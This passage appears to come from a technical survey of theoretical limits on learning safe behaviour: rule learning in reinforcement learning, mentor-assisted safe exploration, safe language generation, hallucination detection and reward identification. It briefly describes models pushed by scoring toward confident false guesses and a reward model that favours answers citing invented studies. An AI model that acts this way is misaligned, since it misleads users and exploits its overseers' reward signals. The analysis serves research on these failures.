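A deadline removes this difficulty. Suppose the agent must reach the good state within 1,000 steps. If $p$ is one in a million, even the right action succeeds only about 0.1% of the time, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the chance of success. If $p is large enough to matter within 1,000 steps, the learner will soon see the move. To learn finite-horizon rules, Yang and colleagues add a small automaton that tracks progress on the rule and gives a reward of 1 when the agent meets it. A known algorithm can then learn to maximise that reward. The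 number of trials guaranteed to be enough grows at least as fast as $H^3$, where $H$ is the deadline in steps, so doubling the deadline multiplies that number by eight or more.

In practice, the theorem matters most when agents run for much longer in use than in training. Suppose a learner saw no decisive move in 100,000 trials and guessed wrong. If $p$ is one in a million, its policy has a 0.1% chance of reaching the bad state in the next 1,000 steps, but a 99.995% chance over 10 million steps.

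The theorem also depends on the environment being unknown. An agent can obey "never call the delete function" in any environment by not calling it, and its developers can remove the function. "Never lose data" is harder, because the agent has to know which actions lose data. Many permission rules are of the easier kind, so the theorem doesn't rule out an agent learning to follow them.

*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gave the first method for learning such rules without estimating the environment's transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues tested 15 algorithms, pairing each of three standard learning methods with five ways of turning a rule into rewards, including the one from that paper. They used an environment from their proof, with $p$ between one in ten and one in a thousand, and allowed up to 100,000 sampled steps.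 For each $p$, the algorithms became reliable with enough samples, but the number needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as $p$ fell. A grid with trap squares gave similar results. These experiments show that published algorithms have the predicted weakness, but both environments were tiny and one came from the proof itself, so the results don't show how often real tasks depend on such rare events.

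### What restores the guarantee

One remedy is to assume more about the environment. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, give the learner a number $T$, called the recurrence time. Every run eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and $T$ is roughly the number of steps after which the run has very probably visited every state in such a group twice. Its behaviour up to that point shows what it will keep doing forever. In the pair of environments above, a smaller $p$ means a larger $T$, so knowing $T$ limits how rare the decisive move can be.

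The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from its trials. Until it has tried an action often enough, it assumes the action leads to certain success, which gives it a reason to try the action again. The number of steps on which its policy is poor is at most polynomial in $T$, $1/\varepsilon$ and the number of states and actions.

If the developer knows only the smallest transition probability $p_{\min}$ in an environment with $n$ states, the paper gives the bound

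$$T \le 2n\,\frac{\ln(\varepsilon/2)}{\ln\!\left(1-p_{\min}^{\,n}\right)}.$$

This restores the guarantee in principle, but the bound can be very large. With ten states, every possible transition having a probability of at least 10%, and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, it is about 740 billion steps. The true recurrence time may be far smaller. It was 19 steps in a grid with 12 states and four actions that Perez and colleagues tested.

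Even with $T = 19$, their formula requires about 71 million trials of an action in a given state before the algorithm treats the action as known. The resulting policy is guaranteed, with 90% confidence, to be within 30 percentage points of the best one. The program took about 40 minutes, and the policy was optimal in every run that Perez and colleagues observed. They suggest that the algorithm needs far fewer trials in practice than the formula requires.

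Another remedy is to change the objective so that the distant future matters less. Reinforcement learning usually *discounts* rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a reward 10,000 steps ahead counts less than 1/20,000 as much as an immediate one.

Discounting and deadlines both make an objective *uniformly continuous*, and Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) show in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. They treat an objective as a function that gives each infinite history a score. The objective is uniformly continuous if, for every $\varepsilon$, there is a horizon $H$ such that any two histories with the same first $H$ steps have scores within $\varepsilon$ of each other. The learner can therefore ignore everything after step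 $H$, changing any history's score by at most $\varepsilon$.

The learner also has to find $H$. If a program can compute the score of any history to any accuracy, the objective is uniformly continuous and a program can also compute a suitable $H$. The rule "always locked" is not continuous, because if someone unlocks the cabinet after a million steps, the score falls from 1 to 0 even though the first million steps match those of a history that keeps the rule.

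Yang and colleagues use this result to show that several objectives from earlier papers are learnable. One comes from a version of temporal logic in which "always" and "eventually" expire with a fixed probability at each step. If that probability is one in a thousand, the first 4,600 or so steps determine the score of a simple "always" rule to within 1%. Another objective combines discounting with a *reward machine*, a small automaton whose rewards depend on what the agent has already done. An objective can also be learnable without being continuous. For example, an objective that penalises only one particular history, which never settles into a repeating pattern, is not continuous, but any policy with finite memory avoids the penalty with certainty, so a learner needs no data to find an optimal policy.

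These learnable objectives are weaker than the original rules. Suppose an agent takes a one-in-a-million risk of unlocking the cabinet at every step. If the "always" rule expires with probability one in a thousand per step, the risk lowers the agent's score by only about 0.1%, but the same policy is certain to break the original rule eventually. Researchers often choose settings close enough to the limit that the best policy for the weaker objective is also best for the original rule. But how close the settings must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the original problem remains.

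A third option is to accept a guarantee that holds only in the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) covers a somewhat wider family, the $\omega$-regular rules, which a finite automaton can check on infinite histories. It proves that an algorithm can learn an optimal policy for any of these rules in the limit, without knowing the transition probabilities in advance. According to the paper, earlier methods all needed a parameter whose value is generally unknown to guarantee an optimal policy.

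The method first converts the rule into rewards, so that the policy with the best long-run average reward is also the best at keeping the rule. Ordinary rewards, which depend only on the current move, are not enough. Suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that visits once and then drives around forever has the same long-run average reward as one that drives around forever without visiting. The paper therefore uses a reward machine that tracks progress on the rule and records every transition seen so far. It rewards the agent for staying in a loop of states that, based on those transitions, appears to keep the rule.

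The algorithm then solves a series of discounted problems. In round $k$ it uses the discount factor $1-1/k$ and allows an error of at most $1/k$ and a failure probability of at most $1/k^2$. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round onwards, every policy the algorithm returns is optimal. As with the ornithologist in the first section, the learner can never tell whether it has reached that point, and the paper confirms that the time needed cannot be bounded.

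### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The algorithms above can start again after a failure, either by resetting the environment or by using a simulator, so entering the bad state wastes only one trial. The optimistic algorithm of Perez and colleagues deliberately tries the actions it has the least data on, which is reasonable in a simulator but not with a live database.

Learning without resets is easier if the agent can always recover. *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (Křetínský, 2018) considers environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other. If the agent knows which transitions are possible and a lower bound on their probabilities, it can satisfy an $\omega$-regular rule with probability 1 while learning to earn close to the best long-run average reward. The assumption that every state can be reached from every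 other fails if even one action is irreversible.

Suppose an agent must open one of two unlabelled valves, and one of them floods the building. If it can learn about a valve only by opening it, no method gives it better than an even chance of avoiding the flood in the worst case. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees essentially try every behaviour to see what works. The guarantees are also about average performance. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in its first million steps has an error rate of 0.1%, but that low average doesn't help if the first mistake is fatal.

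Plaut, Zhu and Russell let the agent ask a mentor, such as a doctor supervising a medical system. At each of $T$ steps the agent sees an input and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows what it would do, and the agent does that. Let $\mu_t$ be an action's chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened before. The agent's *regret* is

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(\text{mentor's action}) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(\text{agent's action}).$$

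Each product is the chance of getting through all $T$ steps safely, so the regret is the extra risk of catastrophe from using the agent instead of the mentor. The agent never observes $\mu_t$, and the mentor's answers are its only feedback.

To learn about inputs it didn't ask the mentor about, the agent needs some assumption about how the mentor's answers carry over to them. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that if the agent copies what the mentor would do on a similar input, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most a constant times the distance between the two inputs. The agent doesn't need to know the constant.

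This assumption alone is not enough. The paper proves that, in the worst case, any agent that asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one. The agent also needs to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn.

One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*. For yes/no rules, this is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner by choosing inputs one at a time. It can be infinite even when the VC dimension is small. Thresholds on a continuous scale have VC dimension 1, but an adversary can force mistakes indefinitely by asking about the midpoint of the remaining range and declaring every guess wrong. The other sufficient condition is a finite VC dimension together with a limit on the adversary, who can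 choose only the distribution that inputs are drawn from and can't concentrate it on too small a region.

Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret approaches zero as $T$ grows. The share of steps on which the agent asks a question also approaches zero, although the total number of questions can keep growing. If that total grew like the square root of $T$, the agent would ask 1,000 times over a million steps (once in every 1,000) and 10,000 times over 100 million steps (once in every 10,000). The regret result is unusually strong because it limits the total extra risk over the whole run, not just the average risk per step.

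In that model, the agent's performance is always compared with the mentor's on the same sequence of inputs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, in which actions can permanently change what happens next and the agent is never reset. The paper's algorithm has regret and a number of questions that both grow more slowly than time. An agent that fell early into a state where it could earn nothing would lose reward at every later step, so its regret would grow in proportion to time. The guarantee therefore implies that such early falls become improbable over long runs, if the comparison policy avoids them.

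Asking for help gets around the two-environment argument because the agent no longer needs a rare event to learn which action leads to the good state. A mentor who knows can tell it in one answer, whatever $p$ is. But the guarantee in the 2024 paper only compares the agent with the mentor. If the mentor would also have opened the wrong valve, the agent has no regret even though the building floods.

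Local generalisation is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. A command that deletes a temporary folder and one that deletes a whole disk may differ by a single character. The assumption then helps only if the measure of distance reflects what the commands do and so places them far apart. The algorithm can take any suitable description of the agent's situation as input and doesn't need detailed knowledge of that description, but a suitable one has to exist. The mentor must also answer before the agent acts, which may be hard if the agent takes many actions a second.

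An agent without a mentor needs another kind of outside information. Plaut and colleagues discuss two earlier algorithms from the 2020s that are guaranteed to satisfy safety constraints the agent doesn't know at the start. Both assume that the agent begins with a policy known to be safe with some margin, that it periodically returns to a starting state, and that it can observe how unsafe each action was.

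## Can a system learn from examples what it must not say?

A language model learns mostly from text that people wrote. This text contains many things the model may say, but it rarely marks what the model must not say, such as a false statement, a dangerous instruction or someone's password. Learning theorists study an idealised version of this problem, in which the learner sees only *positive examples*, which are members of the set it is trying to learn.

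In this field, a *language* is any set of strings, such as all true statements or all acceptable replies. The learner knows a list of candidate languages and knows that one of them is the target. An adversary reveals the target's strings one at a time, in any order, and must eventually reveal every one. The learner never finds out whether its guesses are right.

### Gold's theorem and Angluin's condition

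In his 1967 paper, Gold also asked when a learner can identify a language in the limit, meaning that from some point on its guesses are always correct. He proved that positive examples alone are not enough if the candidate languages include every finite language and at least one infinite one.

An example with infinite languages shows why. Let numbers stand for strings, and let $E_n$ contain all the even numbers plus the first $n$ odd numbers, so that $E_2$ contains 1, 3 and every even number. The candidate languages are $E_0, E_1, E_2, \dots$ and $\mathbb{N}$, the set of all natural numbers.

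The adversary reveals even numbers until the learner names $E_0$. If the learner never does, the target is $E_0$ and the learner has failed. Otherwise the adversary reveals 1 and continues with numbers from $E_1$ until the learner names $E_1$, then reveals 3, and so on. If the learner names the right candidate every time, the adversary reveals every natural number. The target is then $\mathbb{N}$, and the learner has infinitely often named a language that is too small.

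The learner cannot avoid this by naming $\mathbb{N}$ from the start. If the target is $E_2$, every number the adversary reveals also belongs to $\mathbb{N}$, so no example ever contradicts the guess. Positive examples can show that a guess is too small but not that it is too large. Unlike the diagonal arguments in the second section, this one applies even to learners with unlimited computing power.

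Dana Angluin found the exact condition for success in 1980. Each candidate $L$ must have a *telltale*, a finite set of strings from $L$ such that no candidate containing the whole set is a proper subset of $L$. (A program also needs a way to list each telltale.) In the example, the largest odd number in $E_n$ is a telltale, because any candidate with that number contains all of $E_n$. But $\mathbb{N}$ has no telltale, since any finite set of numbers fits inside some $E_n$. Without $\mathbb{N}$ on the list, the learner could succeed by naming the smallest candidate that fits the examples.

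### Producing valid strings without identifying the language

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan set an easier task in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). From some point on, the learner must output only new strings that belong to the target, but it doesn't have to know which candidate the target is. They proved that an algorithm can do this for every countable collection of infinite languages, meaning one that can be listed as $L_1, L_2, L_3, \dots$. The task is trivial in the example above because all the candidates contain the even numbers, so the learner can output an even number that the adversary hasn't revealed yet.

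In general, the algorithm considers the first $t$ candidates at step $t$ and drops any that lack a revealed string. A remaining candidate is *critical* if every earlier remaining candidate contains it, and the algorithm outputs a new string from the last critical candidate. Suppose the target is $L_z$. Each earlier candidate that lacks part of $L_z$ drops out once the adversary reveals a string missing from it, and $L_z$ is critical after all of them have dropped out. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that every critical candidate after $L_z$ in the list is then a subset of $L_z$, so any string from it is valid. No program can directly check whether one infinite set contains another, so the algorithm compares the candidates on longer and longer finite lists of strings.

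The theorem gives no bound on when the invalid outputs will stop. *GenLimitLib* (Li and Zhang, 2026), a library of machine-checked proofs covering 30 papers in this field, distinguishes three versions of the guarantee. Generation in the limit allows the time after which all outputs are valid to depend on the target and on the order of the examples. The nonuniform version is stricter, because the number of examples needed may depend only on the target. The uniform version requires one number that works for the whole collection.

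Marcelo Arenas and colleagues showed in 2025 that even for simple classes of languages, the number of examples needed can exceed any computable bound. For example, take a program that halts after $N$ steps. Let languages $A$ and $B$ both contain the strings $c_1, \dots, c_N$, and let each also contain infinitely many strings that the other lacks. If the adversary reveals $c_1, \dots, c_N$ first, any new string the learner produces is outside at least one of the two languages, so every learner needs more than $N$ examples for one of them. Checking whether $c_i$ belongs is easy, because we only have to run the program for $i$ steps. But a short program can run for a very long time before halting, and no computable function of its length bounds $N$.

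A developer may care more about how many invalid outputs a system produces than about when they stop. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) raises the question of how these two quantities trade off, and Li and Zhang answer it for one family of languages. Language $i$ in this family contains the first $i$ blocks from a series of finite blocks, plus an infinite set of its own. A learner that has seen exactly the first $k$ blocks can guess that the target is language $k$ and output a string from that language's own set, or guess that the target is a later language and output a string from the next block. Suppose the target is language 100 and each block has ten strings. A learner that always makes the first guess can make 99 mistakes, but none once it has seen 991 examples. One that always makes the second guess makes at most one mistake, but that mistake may come after 1,000 examples.

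### Adding examples of harmful text

*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds a second unknown language, $H$, which contains the harmful strings and may overlap with the desired language, $K$. The adversary reveals strings from both, labelled "desired" or "harmful", and the learner must output new strings that are in $K$ but not in $H$. If only finitely many such strings exist, or none, the learner must eventually stop outputting strings.

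The harmful examples are only positive examples of $H$, so the learner still lacks negative evidence about $H$. A string labelled "desired" may turn out to be harmful later, and no string is ever labelled harmless. Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that no learner can identify the safe strings for every choice of candidates. In their proof, every integer is desired, so the learner must work out $H$ from harmful examples alone. Each time the learner names the right safe language for the evidence so far, the adversary labels one more integer harmful, as in the argument for Gold's theorem.

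A learner that only has to produce safe strings, and output nothing when there are none left, also fails. Let the desired language be $\mathbb{N}$, and let the harmful language be either $\mathbb{N}$ or one of the $E_n$. The adversary starts as if only the even numbers were harmful. Whenever the learner outputs an odd number that is still safe, the adversary increases $n$ until $E_n$ includes that number, and labels it harmful. If the learner eventually stops producing safe odd numbers, the adversary keeps the current $E_n$, and the learner fails because infinitely many safe numbers remain. If the learner never stops, the harmful language is $\mathbb{N}$, and the learner fails because it produces output infinitely often when it should eventually output nothing.

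Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, which holds even if the learner has an oracle that reports whether a given pair of languages leaves any safe strings. They also claim (Theorem 5.1) that safe generation is at least as hard as identifying a language. Their proof uses a safe generator to build a learner that identifies languages. At step $t$, this learner compares pairs of candidates by giving the generator $t$ examples of each, treating one as the desired language and the other as the harmful one. If the generator outputs a string that belongs only to the desired language, the harmful language does not contain the desired one. The learner uses these comparisons to put smaller candidates before larger ones that contain them, and names the first candidate in the order.

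The proof in the January 2026 version has a gap. It assumes a single time after which the safe generator is right about every pair, but the definition guarantees only a separate time for each pair. New candidates enter the comparison at every step, so the generator may never be right about all of them at once.

The proof would fail even if every comparison were right, because it also assumes that by some time the examples have eliminated every candidate that lacks part of the target. Each such candidate is eventually eliminated, but if there are infinitely many, there may be no time by which all of them have been. Suppose the candidates are $\mathbb{N}, E_0, E_1, \dots$ and the adversary reveals 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. From the third step onwards, the smallest candidate that fits is always some $E_n$, so the learner never names $\mathbb{N}$ again. A learner with unlimited computing power could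 sort the candidates without a safe generator, but by Gold's theorem it would still fail.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove their result for a relaxed task, in which the learner may output anything if the set of safe strings is finite or empty. The direct argument above does not cover this version, because it ends in a case where every number is harmful, so the relaxed task allows any output.

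A longer argument of the same kind seems to settle the question. Let the desired language be $\mathbb{N}$ or one of the $E_n$. Let the harmful language be either all the even numbers or one of the sets $F_m$, which contain the multiples of 4 plus every even number up to $2m$. The adversary starts with some $E_n$ and $F_m$ and reveals all $n$ odd numbers in $E_n$. The only new safe strings are then even numbers above $2m$ that are not multiples of 4. Whenever the learner outputs one, the adversary increases $m$ to make it harmful and adds the next odd number to the desired language. If the learner stops outputting such numbers, it fails on the current pair, which has infinitely many safe strings. If it never stops, the desired language in the limit is $\mathbb{N}$ and the harmful one is the even numbers. Every odd number is then safe, but the learner has output harmful even numbers infinitely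 often. This argument does not appear in the paper and has not been peer reviewed, though its steps are easy to check.

Safe generation is possible under some conditions, such as when every possible pair of desired and harmful languages leaves infinitely many safe strings. Anastasopoulos and colleagues combine the smallest plausible desired language with the largest plausible harmful one. A largest one may not exist, but the learner can instead use the first harmful candidate on its list that fits the examples. Any candidate that lacks a harmful string eventually drops out, so the learner settles on one that contains all of the harmful language $H$. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm eventually supplies subsets of the desired language $K$, and by assumption each subset has infinitely many strings outside the harmful candidate.

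Another sufficient condition is that only finitely many desired strings are harmful. An ordinary generator then works, because it never outputs a string it has already seen, and the adversary must eventually reveal all the harmful ones. But the generator may output harmful strings before that happens.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that an overly broad definition of harm can make the task impossible, while the task is achievable under narrow definitions. The direct argument depends on such a broad definition, since the learner can never rule out that everything is harmful. A developer can remove that possibility from the list of candidates, but the guarantee then holds only if the true harmful language is still on the list.

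### Detecting errors

If a generator can't be guaranteed to avoid errors, a separate program might catch them. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study a detector that receives examples from a target language of true statements and can check whether a model would output any given string. The detector must eventually reach the correct answer about whether all the model's outputs are true, and never change it afterwards. They prove that such a detector exists for a collection of languages if and only if a learner can identify every language in the collection from positive examples.

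One direction is straightforward, because a detector that has identified the target can check the model's possible outputs one by one and report an error when it finds one outside the target. The earlier example shows what goes wrong in the other direction. Suppose the model outputs every natural number, and the target is $\mathbb{N}$ or one of the $E_n$. The adversary reveals numbers from $E_0$ until the detector reports that the model makes errors, then moves to $E_1$, and so on. If the detector reports errors at every stage, the target is $\mathbb{N}$, so the detector has reported errors infinitely often for a model that makes none.

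Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a collection of sets: the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. They mistakenly say that no detector exists for it. The number $i$ alone is a telltale for the multiples of $i$, because any candidate that contains $i$ also contains all its multiples. A learner can identify the target by taking the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen, so a detector exists. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem.

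Labelled errors make detection possible for every countable collection, provided the adversary must eventually present every string, true or false, with the correct label. A statement labelled false can show that a candidate is too large, which no true statement can do. The learner can then find the target by enumeration.

These labels are more informative than those in safe generation, where strings outside $H$ are never labelled as such. If someone eventually labelled every string as harmful or harmless, the learner could identify $H$ in the same way.

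Karbasi and colleagues see their result as theoretical support for training on human feedback, in which raters mark bad answers as well as good ones. The theorem explains why a marked error can provide information that no amount of correct text contains. But it assumes that every string eventually gets a correct label, while human raters label only a tiny share of possible answers and make mistakes. The theorem also doesn't establish how many labels a useful detector needs.

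### Validity and breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm becomes valid by switching to smaller and smaller languages. In the example with the $E_n$, a generator that outputs only even numbers is always valid, but it misses every odd number when the target is $\mathbb{N}$. An assistant that answered only questions about the weather could avoid harmful answers in the same way.

Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, compare two ways of measuring how much of the target a generator covers. One ranks the target's strings, for example by importance, and measures the share of the first $n$ that the generator produces as $n$ grows. Their earlier work showed that, for any countable collection of possible targets, a generator can reach a share of one half while eventually producing only valid strings. It can't guarantee more, because it isn't allowed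 to output strings that the adversary has already revealed, and the adversary can reveal about half of the target's strings first. If the generator produces $C$ strings per example, the share it can guarantee rises to $C/(C+1)$, or 90% for nine strings.

A generator can cover half of the strings overall and still leave out everything on one topic, so Kleinberg and Wei also measure coverage in every sufficiently large region. On this measure, the best share a generator can guarantee ranges from zero to one half, depending on the candidate targets. When the strings lie along a line, one generator can achieve the best possible share for every target. In two or more dimensions, the best generator for one target may have to cover less of another. Language models usually represent text as points in a space of many dimensions, so their developers may have to decide which candidate targets matter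 most.

Allowing a generator to miss some valid strings can make the rest of its task easier. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) considers languages recognised by a small *finite automaton*, a machine that reads a string letter by letter and has at most $s$ internal states. Its algorithm settles on an automaton that disagrees with the true one on only finitely many strings. Two such automata can be run together as one machine with at most $s^2$ states. If they disagreed on a string with $s^2$ or more letters, this machine would pass through some state twice, and repeating the letters read between those visits would give infinitely many disagreements. So they disagree only on short strings, and the generator avoids those. It eventually makes no errors, and with an alphabet of $k$ letters it misses at most on the order of $k^{2s-2}$ valid strings. For two letters and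 ten states, that is about 260,000, up to a constant factor.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies generators that may keep producing invalid strings forever, as long as the share of steps with errors stays below a limit. For countable collections, this allowance does not increase the breadth that can be guaranteed under the ranked measure, because a generator can already cover half the target with only finitely many errors.

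Allowing errors does help for some uncountable collections, which are too large to arrange in a list. For every error rate above zero, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection that some algorithm can generate with errors at that rate but no algorithm can generate with errors at a lower rate. For some other collections, an algorithm can succeed if its errors continue but become ever rarer, such as at steps 10, 100 and 1,000, but not if it may make only finitely many. There is also a collection for which every algorithm can fail to produce even one correct string. These examples are less relevant to software than they may seem, because there are only countably many programs, so the languages that programs can recognise form a countable collection.

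### Guessing and abstaining

Models often produce false statements even when they could say "I don't know". Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers train and score models in ways that reward guessing. This cause is statistical and separate from the computability limits that Xu and colleagues used to argue that hallucination is inevitable.

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what people write. A document that mentions someone's birthday usually gives the date and rarely says that the writer doesn't know it. If the model has never read about the person, no pattern in other people's birthdays reveals the date. A model that imitates such documents well will still give a date, which will be wrong about 364 times in 365.

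Later training could correct this, but many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model can correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Guessing on the other 400 would give it, on average, a score of 640 and 360 false statements, while answering "I don't know" would give it a score of 600 and no false statements. A developer who chooses the model with the higher score would therefore choose the one that guesses, and reinforcement learning with the same scoring would push a model toward guessing.

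A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer loses $c$ points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right gains $p - c(1-p)$ points on average, which is positive only when $p > c/(1+c)$. With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. The model that always guesses would then score −440 in the example. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state such a penalty in their instructions. To benefit, a model must also learn to estimate its own chance of being right.

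Abstaining when the remaining candidates disagree, as in the fourth section, can also make a guarantee hold from the first output instead of only in the limit. If the learner outputs only strings outside every remaining harmful candidate, it never outputs anything harmful, as long as the true harmful language is on its list. In the direct argument above, however, this learner would never output anything, because no harmful example excludes the candidate $\mathbb{N}$.

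A learner that would otherwise have to stay silent can start producing output after a single reliable label of "harmless". If someone labels 101 harmless, the harmful language can't be $\mathbb{N}$ or any $E_n$ that contains 101. The remaining candidates contain no odd number above 99, so the learner can safely output 103, 105 and so on without end. One label is enough here only because the list of candidates is so restricted. If any set of numbers could be the harmful one, the counting argument from the first section would apply, and a label for 101 would give no information about 103.

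## Can the intended goal be learned from behaviour and ratings?

Developers can rarely write down everything they want from a system, so they often have it learn the goal from human behaviour or from people's ratings of what it does. In both cases the system tries to infer a *reward function*, which gives each action in each situation a number for how desirable it is. A policy that maximises the right reward function would pursue the intended goal even in situations that nobody demonstrated or rated.

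*Inverse reinforcement learning* takes a policy, observed through behaviour, and infers a reward function that the policy would maximise. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead looks for a policy that maximises a given reward function. The inverse problem always has many solutions. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and if every reward is zero, all policies are equally good.

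Some of the alternatives look different from each other. Suppose a woman walking home along a straight road loses one point for every step until she arrives. She takes the shortest route, and would do the same if she instead gained one point for each step towards home and lost three for each step away. From ten steps away, the second reward function gives every route home 20 points more than the first, so both rank the routes in the same order. This ambiguity is harmless because an assistant that learned either function would help her take the same route.

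### Wanting A or choosing badly

A more serious ambiguity arises when the learner doesn't know how well people pursue what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns reward functions into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $p(R)$.

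Suppose a person always picks A over B. She may want A and choose well, want B and always choose the option she likes less, or want neither and pick A out of habit. All three explanations predict that she will pick A every time, so watching more of these choices can't separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. In particular, if a reward function $R$ and a planner explain her behaviour, so do $-R$ and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward function it is given and then acts as the original planner would. The two explanations predict the same behaviour in every possible situation.

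Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Bob has been playing very confidently, but Alice has a full house that only one possible hand can beat, and she calls. She may want money and have judged from her cards that she would probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he would win. The two goals are opposites in this hand, yet both explain the call. To tell which goal she has, we would normally watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we already rely on many assumptions about people when we interpret what they do.

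Armstrong and Mindermann give two reasons why preferring simpler explanations doesn't help a learner reject perverse ones, such as that a person who always picks A wants B. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function. One reason is that an explanation and its opposite differ by only a pair of minus signs, so their programs have about the same length.

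The other is that some useless explanations are almost as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that she gets one point for doing whatever she does. Either program needs little more than a description of her behaviour, which any explanation must include. A reasonable explanation must also specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation would have to specify how much of each price was a mistake, which can't be worked out from the prices alone.

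The argument from minus signs is weaker than it looks because small differences in length can matter. If each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, as in Solomonoff's predictor, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But the true explanation may not be the shorter one, since a program that minimises is about as short as one that maximises. The argument from useless explanations is more damaging because it implies that preferring simpler explanations favours false ones. It depends on the claim that reasonable explanations are much longer than useless ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments but present only as a conjecture.

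### What each kind of data leaves open

Suppose we do know how a person's behaviour depends on the reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what remains unknown about that function even with unlimited data. In the paper, data are sufficient for a purpose if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same result for that purpose.

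| Data, in unlimited supply | What remains open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| The best policy, including all equally good actions | Any change that leaves the same actions best | yes |
| The policy of an expert who errs at random, and less often when errors cost more | Changes like those in the walking example, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible results | yes |
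| Comparisons of any stretches of behaviour, with random errors of the same kind | Only rewards for impossible moves | yes |
| Comparisons of any stretches of behaviour, without errors | At least the scale, and in some environments everything except the order and sign of the rewards | not always |
| Choices between gambles over whole histories | The scale, some changes like those in the walking example, and rewards for moves that can never come up | yes |

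Raters who never make mistakes can provide less information than raters who do. Suppose a rater values outcome A above B and B above C. If the values are 10, 9 and 0, she should prefer B to an even gamble between A and C, but if they are 10, 1 and 0, she should prefer the gamble. If she never makes mistakes, she ranks the three outcomes the same way in both cases. But if she errs more often when two outcomes are close in value, the frequency of her errors shows how close they are. This works only if her errors follow the assumed pattern exactly, which Skalse and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

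A reward function that is good enough in one environment may fail in another. Suppose a delivery robot's short cut leads to a dry path half the time and to mud the other half. A reward of 2 for dry ground and 0 for mud gives an average of 1, and so does 0 for dry ground and 2 for mud, so an expert's choices fit both. If the path is then dry all summer, one function gives the short cut a value of 2 and the other gives it 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function inferred from an expert's policy may assign any value to an action wherever the probabilities of its results have changed. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's result as well as the action itself.

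### Learning a reward model from comparisons

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning on human ratings, its answers often get their scores from a *reward model*, which the developers fit to people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}},$$

where $r$ is the true reward. An answer that is one point better then wins 73% of the time.

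A reward model can be very accurate on the comparisons it learned from and still produce a bad policy. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves this for reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its known features. As the number of comparisons grows, the model's error on similar comparisons approaches zero. Yet in some cases, a policy that always gives the answer the model scores highest still falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 points of true reward on average, however many comparisons there are.

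For example, suppose a model can give a correct answer, worth 1 point, or a vague answer or one that cites an invented study, each worth 0. In 9,999 of 10,000 comparisons, raters choose between a correct answer and a vague one. In the remaining one, the choice is between a correct answer and one that cites an invented study. By the formula, the rater has a 27% chance of preferring the invented study. If the rater does, the best-fitting scores are about 1 for correct answers, 0 for vague ones, and the highest score the reward model allows for invented studies, because they won their only comparison. If that maximum is 5, the reward model is off by 5 points on one comparison in 10,000, or 0.0005 points on average. But a policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer will cite invented studies every time.

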